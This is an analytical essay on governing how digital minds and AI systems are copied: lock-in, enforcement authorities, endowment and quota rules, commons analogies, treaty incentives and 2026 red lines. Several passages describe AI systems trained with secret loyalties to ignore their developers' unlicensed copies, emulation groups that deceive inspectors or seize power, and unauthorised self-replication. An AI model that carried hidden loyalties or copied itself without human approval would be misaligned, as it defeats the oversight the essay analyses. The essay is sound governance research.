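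*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives figures for estimating the cost of close surveillance. It puts the rent of eight A100 chips at about $10 an hour and their computing power as probably equal to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. The paper cites past falls in the price of computation of between 6-fold and 300-fold a decade. If that continued, the annual cost would drop to $0.7 trillion in 12 to 39 years. Digital minds would be harder to watch this closely, because their numbers can grow as fast as the watchers' can. If a watcher needs as much hardware as a mind, watching every mind constantly would take half of all computing capacity, while having each watcher check a hundred minds in turn would take about 1 per cent.

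### Keeping the rules from changing

Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds, or interpret old rules in new ways. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence would make nearly all of this drift avoidable, and that an institution with overwhelming power could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Storing the rules is the easy part. Suppose the authority keeps three copies of a file, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage to a particular bit. A majority vote among the copies gets that bit wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, the error rate falls to about one in 100 million. These figures assume independent errors, so the authority would also keep the copies far enough apart that one earthquake could not destroy them all.

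Rules also need interpretation. A ban on copying minds may not make clear whether it covers backups or speeding up a mind tenfold. The authority could store an AI system that understood what the founders wanted and start it afresh for each hard case. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill compares this to asking Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

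The stored judge would still have to learn about the case, and learning might change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions. For routine work, the authority could keep resetting its systems to a tested state and have less experienced copies check the more experienced ones. A majority vote removes random drift, but it doesn't protect against an argument that misleads every copy in the same way. An institution that feared such arguments could keep its systems from encountering them, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy.

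Finnveden and his co-authors are confident in their claims about storage and outside threats, but less certain about building loyal systems and preventing drift. They also assume that the institution is already dominant. A dominant institution could keep resetting its AI without falling behind rivals, because it could forbid them to let their AIs learn. Enforcing that ban would require power over AI development in general, which is much more than power over copying.

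Distance makes enforcement harder. News of illegal copying four light-years away takes four years to arrive, and a response takes at least four more. Copies that double monthly could double 96 times in those eight years, so they would run out of hardware long before any response arrived. The authority would therefore have to send a loyal enforcer with every group of settlers. *AGI and Lock-in* considers this feasible, since each expedition could carry the same values and an agreed procedure for settling later differences.

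### Who might capture it

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid deviations, or decentralised competition might make the fittest values the most common. An authority that limits copying guards against this competition, but it could itself become the power that takes over.

Rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers and police can launch a coup, or stand aside while others do. If loyal machines take over their work, fewer people will be able to betray the authority, but there will also be fewer who could refuse orders from anyone who gains control of the machines. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if people did not age. If that is right, other people remove most dictators well before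 old age would, so loyal machines would remove a more important check than immortality would.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might seize power, including by using AI systems with secret loyalties. An enforcement system would be an obvious target. Its developers could train it to ignore their own unlicensed copies while enforcing the limit on everyone else. If those copies doubled monthly, a thousand would become a billion in 20 months without anyone seeing a coup. Independent teams could test the system for such loyalties, but they would need access to its weights and the skill to find what its developers had hidden.

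Even a small annual risk of seizure becomes large if the authority lasts. At 0.1 per cent a year, the authority has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years without being seized. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be about one in ten million. Ordinary states are also often seized over such periods, but outsiders can usually oppose the new rulers. MacAskill adds that dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, so the outcome could be much worse than rule by a randomly chosen person.

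### Mistakes that nobody can correct

An honest authority could still enforce a bad rule forever. In the earlier example of a population sharing 1,000 units of resources, total welfare is highest with 368 people. Suppose the founders set the limit at 100 because they care more about average welfare. If later generations adopt the total view, they will think the limit wastes more than a third of the welfare their resources could produce.

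The authority could leave some ways to change its rules. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Voting is an awkward safeguard because whoever licenses copies also decides who gets to vote. If a hundred lineages have one mind and one vote each, and the authority licenses another hundred copies of one mind, that lineage has 101 of the 200 votes. Giving each lineage one vote would prevent this, but a lineage of a million minds would then have no more say than a lineage of one.

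A single authority also removes some of the ways societies learn from failure. Bostrom points out that when one state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its rivals may overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run places. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because they saw richer and happier societies abroad. Under a worldwide limit on copying, nobody could point to a society that had tried a different limit. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies. For instance, it could allow different limits in different regions as long as minds from the fast-growing ones could not claim resources elsewhere, though it could also end this arrangement at any time.

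### An authority that controls only copying

Most of these drawbacks would be smaller if the authority could only limit copying and left everything else to many independent parties. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that inhabitants would hardly notice, because it would only enforce a few background conditions. States could also create a narrow authority by treaty. MacAskill describes two countries that build all their military and law-enforcement AI to obey a shared treaty, and verify each other's systems. Such a treaty could contain a single rule about copying. Verification would require reading an AI system's goals from its weights, which nobody can yet do reliably.

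The authority would still have to find out what other people's machines were doing. An inspector who measures only electricity cannot tell a data centre that runs a thousand digital lawyers from one that forecasts the weather. Limiting total computing power would avoid inspecting what the machines run, but it would restrict the weather forecasters too, and owners could still fill their remaining machines with copies. A limit on minds therefore requires some inspection of software, which would expose trade secrets, military plans and perhaps private thoughts. An automated inspector could reduce this exposure by reporting only whether a site had complied and deleting the rest, but anyone who could alter its software could change what it reports.

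Enforcing the limit would give the authority more power than inspection would. An authority that can switch off any data centre can threaten any business that depends on one and the life of any digital mind that runs in one. The authority would also need to defend itself. *AGI and Lock-in* lists three things that a dominant institution would probably have to prevent: weapons of mass destruction in other hands, rivals of similar strength, and unauthorised departures into space. Preventing these is separate from limiting copying, but an authority that could prevent none of them might not keep its limit in force for long. If it could prevent all three, it would also be strong enough to collect taxes and allocate territory, whatever its charter said.

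A charter might be enough to keep the authority narrow if the authority were a reliable machine. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would expand its powers as human bureaucracies tend to. The methods that could preserve a constitution for millions of years could also keep an enforcer to its one task, and even make it shut down under conditions written into its goals. Whether the authority would stay narrow depends largely on whether people can build such an enforcer before they need one. They probably can't, because owners could fill their machines with copies within the first year, while a trustworthy enforcer may take much longer to build. In the meantime, humans would have to do the monitoring themselves or rely on AI they did not fully trust.

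A temporary authority might cover that period. MacAskill's follow-up essay, *How to make the future better*, gives the example of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive agreements started after five years, and these came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. But Intelsat could not disarm its members. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks that even a minimal set of shared rules could grow into a much more complete one in the same way. An expiry date would stop this only if the other parties still had enough power by then to enforce it.

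## Limiting reproduction without concentrated control

If no single authority limits copying, independent states have to adopt limits and hold one another to them. Writers on digital minds have proposed several rules states could use, most of which apply to whoever makes a new mind.

### Rules for makers

Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether humans would accept them for themselves. Suppose people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would soon restrict this, because a few people would make enormous numbers of children they couldn't support. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota. Shulman and Bostrom argue that rules that would be fair to humans who could reproduce that fast may also be fair to digital minds who can.

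A bond requirement limits how many copies people can make to the number they can endow. A copy that costs $2 an hour to run needs about $17,500 a year, so at a 5 per cent return an endowment of about $350,000 would support it for ever. Someone with $10 million could make 28 such copies and would then have to save before making another. The law would have to stop new minds from spending their endowments on copies of their own. Otherwise the same $350,000 could pass down a chain of a thousand minds, leaving all but the last with nothing.

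The size of the endowment also matters. In the earlier free-entry example, the wage starts at $50 an hour and varies as L^(-1/3). Suppose creators collect their copies' wages. An endowment that yields only $2 an hour hardly changes the outcome, because the creator gives up $2 of investment income instead of paying $2 in rent, and copying continues until the wage falls to $2. If the endowment must yield $12, copying stops at a wage of $12, and each copy has $10 an hour of endowment income left after paying its $2 in costs. A $10 tax on the hardware also stops copying at $12, but the copy gets none of the $10.

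| Rule | Growth in labour when copying stops | Wage | Left for each copy after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15,625-fold | $2 | $0 |
| Endowment that yields $12 an hour | 72-fold | $12 | $10 |
| Hardware tax of $10 an hour | 72-fold | $12 | $0 |
| Auctioned permits for eight times the labour | 8-fold | $25 | $0 |
| Half of land rents, paid to the original people | 15,625-fold | $2 | $0 |
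| Half of land rents, paid to every mind | 30,518-fold | $1.60 | $0 |

A tax on land rents doesn't slow copying, because it doesn't reduce the profit from making another copy. It could still make the original people rich. With no limit on copying, half of the rents would be about $7,800 for each hour that a human used to work. In the last row, the dividend rewards copying, as equal shares of output did in the earlier example.

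A government that relied on a hardware tax to pay dividends would be tempted to keep the tax low. A $10 tax raises $723 for each original hour of work, while a $1 tax raises $4,630 because it allows 64 times as many copies.

Quotas control numbers directly, and they can rise as resources do. If resources grow by 10 per cent a year and quotas by 5 per cent, resources per member double about every 15 years. But a quota on minds may fail to limit labour. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, given enough hardware. One mind running a thousand times as fast could do much of the work of a thousand copies while needing only one permit. Governments may also issue too many permits to their own firms, as European governments did when the EU's carbon market opened in 2005. The price of a permit had fallen almost to zero by 2007.

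Liability makes creators pay for the damage their copies do. If a copy causes an average of $3 of damage an hour, copying stops when the wage falls to $5 an hour, instead of $2. But courts wouldn't normally count a fall in other workers' wages as damage, so liability does little to prevent overcrowding. It also fails when the creator can't pay, or when the copy doesn't care what happens to itself. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that the threat of personal punishment won't deter a mind willing to sacrifice itself for its group. They suggest that sanctions may have to target the group's goals or the mind's creators.

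### Votes for copies

Voting rules matter because a lineage that multiplied fast enough could repeal all the other rules. Suppose that 1,000 people vote and one of them starts a lineage that doubles every month. If each copy can vote, after ten months the lineage has 1,024 votes against everyone else's 999. It could abolish the endowment rule and award itself the land. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might have to share their vote with their copies. The lineage would then still have one vote in 1,000, which removes a reason to copy. The *Propositions* also raise the possibility of giving minds produced by illegal mass copying less political power than similar minds created lawfully.

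This disadvantages copies, who had no say in how they came to exist. A company has no vote to share, so the minds it makes might get none, however long they live or however much tax they pay. A blog post, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list more generally as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, arguing that it adapts the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which the Declaration's basic categories won't survive. That criticism seems fair for voting, because if two copies can merge, or one can pause for a century, it isn't obvious what fraction of a vote each should have.

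Hanson objects to any strong limits on reproduction. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he says that people who want such limits to weaken selection seem committed to cultural drift whatever the consequences, and he doubts that governments can manage it. This objection applies less to an endowment rule than to a fixed quota, because lineages that earn more can still make more copies. For the same reason, an endowment rule only slows selection.

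### How equals enforce a limit

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without a central government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes Törbel, a Swiss village where a rule dating from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule worked rather like an endowment, since a villager needed winter fodder before he could graze another cow. Cows are easy to count, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule.

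Ostrom drew eight principles from communities like this. Their members know who may use the resource, and they adapt the rules to local conditions. Users help make the rules, and the monitors are users or answer to them. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences. People can settle disputes cheaply, and outside governments let them organise. Larger systems consist of nested smaller groups. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found that the evidence generally supported the principles.

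Some of them would work badly for digital minds. Small penalties for a first offence make sense when a neighbour may have miscounted his cows. But a lineage that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month, so it could become unmanageable while the community was still issuing warnings.

In 1999, Ostrom and her colleagues listed further obstacles to global agreements. Such agreements involve more participants with less in common, and the resources they cover affect one another. Change may be too fast for people to learn by trial and error. States generally cannot be bound without their consent, so a reluctant one can demand concessions. There is also only one planet, so a different global rule cannot be tried elsewhere. Fast change and the need for consent seem to be the worst obstacles to a limit on copying. The number of participants may matter less than usual, because a handful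 of countries hold most of the world's AI chips and could start without the rest.

### Policing in beehives and bodies

Honeybee workers limit one another's reproduction without anyone in charge. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs. The biologist Kirk Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs, but that only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. A worker's egg is therefore about 1.3 per cent as likely as a queen's to produce an adult male.

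The worker bees that police egg-laying would themselves gain from laying eggs. A worker shares half of her genes with her own son, a quarter with the queen's son and about an eighth with a half-sister's son, and most workers are half-sisters because the queen mates with many males. Natural selection therefore favours both laying eggs and eating other workers' eggs. Policing also seems to discourage workers from laying. In 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared ten species of wasps and bees and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing was more effective.

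However, policing depends on recognising the offence. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, can produce daughters without mating, and other workers fail to eat many of their eggs. Around 1990, beekeepers moved some of these bees into the range of a neighbouring subspecies. The near-identical descendants of one worker have since spread between colonies and killed thousands of them. The lineage survives the loss of a colony because its members can move to another.

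Some of the body's controls on cell division work inside each cell. Genes called tumour suppressors stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it kill itself. Elephants have about 20 copies of one of these genes, TP53, while humans have one. Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that about 5 per cent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of humans, although elephants have far more cells that could become cancerous. Developers could build a similar control into software, so that a copy stopped unless it held a valid permit. This would do little to limit models with public weights, since anyone retraining one could try to remove the control.

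Genes can also limit one another's spread. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each of its two versions of a gene normally gets into half of them. A version that cheats gets into more than half, often harming the animal's health or fertility. Most other genes are then passed on less often, so a mutation that suppresses the cheat tends to spread. A population of independent parties could suppress cheats in a similar way if a cheat harmed nearly all of them and each could act against it without much sacrifice.

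States don't resemble beehives or bodies very closely. *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (Kesebir, 2019) lists features of a superorganism, a group that acts much as a single organism does. These include little heritable variation within the group, a common fate, and ways of resolving conflicts in the group's favour. Rival states have plenty of variation and can prosper while others fail, whereas copies of a single mind would start with no variation.

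### Groups of copies that restrain themselves

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of emulations whose members were willing to die for the group. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to social insects. A group could save a well-rested emulation with tested loyalties, run a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy before experience changed its values. Members might accept deletion if they thought it no worse than forgetting an evening, or cared more about the group's aims than their own survival.

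Such a group could limit its own numbers without courts, because members with the same stable values could agree not to make too many copies. If the group had invented a better way to train workers, it would have a reason to do this, since unlimited copying would drive wages down and leave little profit to pay for the research. Such restraint would do little for wages, though, since they fell to $3 in the free-entry example even with a single owner. A group that polices its members perfectly can also still expand without restraint when it competes with outsiders.

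Shulman also describes how rival groups could check one another. Each would contribute copies to a joint inspection team, which would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering. All the inspectors would watch the same sensor feeds, and any of them could independently alert the outside world to a violation. Their messages would be short and public, to make it hard to hide coded information in them, and the team would regularly return to an earlier saved version of itself, forgetting what it had seen. A state could then admit inspectors with less fear that they would leak its secrets.

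The *Propositions* consider a related device, the "treaty bot", an AI that two parties build to enforce an agreement. If they build it together, the less skilled party may miss a flaw that the other has hidden in it. They can avoid this by having the less skilled party design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it, but then the design may not be good enough.

These methods may themselves concentrate power. Shulman says that scaling them up could merge many groups into a global singleton. He thinks emulations would probably try to create one if they could, to escape Malthusian competition among themselves. He warns that the same tools could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for a view he associates with its publisher, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. But tightly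 knit groups wouldn't necessarily merge. The *Propositions* note that better coordination at lower levels can make coordination harder at higher ones, as when firms form a cartel and resist regulation.

Whether a joint inspection system is a singleton depends largely on whether its members can leave. If none can, the system fits Bostrom's definition. If leaving is easy, a state can quit whenever copying looks profitable. An agreement among equals has to let states leave but give them reason to expect a loss if they do.

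### When one state stays out

Suppose a state produces 100 units a month and decides to permit unlimited copying. Copying adds 1 unit in the first month, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, and the gain keeps doubling until hardware limits it to 64 units a month. If nobody stops the copying, the state gains 1,215 units in two years. If other states respond successfully, the copying ends and the state loses 300 units, or three months' output, through sanctions.

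Let *G* be what the state gains before the others respond, *T* its total gain over two years if their response fails, and *F* the penalty if the response works. A state that cares only about its expected gain will keep to the limit if the chance that the response works is above

T / (T + F − G)

If the others control the chip supply well enough to hold the gain from copying to 8 units a month, the two-year total is 175 (last column of the table).

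| Months before the others respond | Chance of success needed if chips are freely available | Chance of success needed if chips are restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 37% |
| 6 | 84% | 39% |
| 9 | 96% | 42% |
| 12 | No chance is high enough | 44% |

Fast detection is essential when chips are freely available, because after ten months the state has gained more than the penalty would take away. Controlling the chip supply matters more than fast detection and allows more time to respond. With restricted chips, a response after a year deters better than a response after three months without restrictions.

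Controlling the supply of AI chips is possible at present because the supply chain is narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and a few firms make nearly all the fast memory. This concentration makes controls easier to enforce, but it gives the countries that host these firms power over everyone else. Supply controls would not remove chips that a state had already stockpiled, and would do little about small models spreading across household devices, which The Straits Times describes as widely available and relatively insecure.

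The chance that a response works depends partly on the balance between attack and defence. If the state can protect its data centres and survive without trade, that chance might be only 60 per cent. The other states would then deter it only if they had restricted its chips. Without restrictions, they would need to impose a penalty of about 817 units, more than eight months' output, even if they responded after three months.

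Strong defence also helps the other states, since a permissive state that grew rich by copying couldn't easily conquer them, so they might decide to tolerate it. If attack is stronger, they can stop the permissive state more easily at first, but they have to do so before it gets ahead. Shulman warns that if its economy doubles in weeks, it could soon be strong enough to disarm the others, or they might abandon their own limits to keep up. A state run by self-sacrificing copies would also be harder to deter. Shulman gives the example of a war that destroys the enemy and kills 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary citizens would regard this as a disaster, but a group of copies could replace its dead by running new copies on captured hardware.

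The other states also need a reason to act. Suppose a response costs 150 units, and an unrestrained copier would cost each of 99 other states 3 units. Together they would lose 297, but no state would spend 150 alone to save 3. They could share the cost, or adopt Törbel's solution and let the enforcers keep the penalty. Since the penalty is 300 units, enforcers would profit on average if the chance of success were above 50 per cent. But enforcers who profit from penalties may accuse innocent states, so somebody else would need to judge the evidence.

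The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with states that stayed out, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. But industry found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, whereas a state that gave up copying would give up much of its potential workforce.

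### Rules in force in 2026

Most statements about AI replication are appeals to governments. Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. An earlier statement from the same series, reported in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommended that governments monitor large data centres and require the shutdown of any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. World Economic Forum (2025) also gives unauthorised self-replication as an example of a red line, but none of these documents is binding.

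The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) gives self-replication without oversight as one example, and reports that supporters want developers to prove in advance that their systems won't cross the lines, rather than only face liability afterwards. This makes sense for replication, because no creator could pay for the damage if control were lost completely.

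A year later, more than 27 heads of state and government signed a call for AI to remain under human control. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) welcomed the call but objected that companies still "set, measure, and judge their own limits". It asked governments to negotiate common thresholds and an authority to verify them. Its main concern, however, is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Chinese officials have shown some interest in that problem too. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a warning about self-improving AI from TC260, China's main AI standards body. The fifth IDAIS meeting mentioned loss of control over autonomous systems, but according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, its stated priorities covered cyberattacks and biological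 misuse.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee (2026) suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that emergency measures like this may be the most rival powers can agree on, because comprehensive rules could take years. A hotline would help states respond to a runaway replicator, but it doesn't limit how many copies either country may run.

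The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on replication. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves as a possible systemic risk, and its binding articles require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks. The accompanying code of practice includes self-replication among the capabilities for developers to consider. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to all developers who sell in the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't limit replication, but it requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents, including some in which they lose control of a model.

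Companies can change their own thresholds at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made replication less prominent in theirs. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware, but the February 2025 version dropped it. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) still lists limits on autonomous replication among the measures dangerous models may need, and says that the industry relies largely on voluntary restraint.

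These rules and proposals all deal with either copying that humans haven't authorised or dangerous models. A company that deliberately ran ten million copies of a safe model would break none of them. That kind of copying is enough for the Malthusian argument, as long as each new copy earns at least what it costs to run.

A treaty that did limit authorised copying would need a way to check how states used their chips. Sampling could make this fairly easy. If a state misuses a fraction *f* of its declared chips and inspectors examine *s* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − f)^s. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a state that misuses 1 per cent of its chips, inspectors need to examine about 300. If the state misuses one in 10,000, they need to examine about 30,000. The sample would miss any chips that the state had not declared.

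Researchers have designed methods for checking how each chip is used, but these mostly cover the training of new models. In a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and inspectors compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training run. To enforce a limit on copying, inspectors would have to identify models that are already trained and running, which may leave no comparable record. Progress has been faster on locating chips. In late 2025, Nvidia developed optional software that uses communication delays to estimate a chip's location. If owners had to use such software, states could see roughly how much declared hardware each had. That might be enough to enforce a cap on computing power, but it wouldn't show how many minds were running on the hardware.
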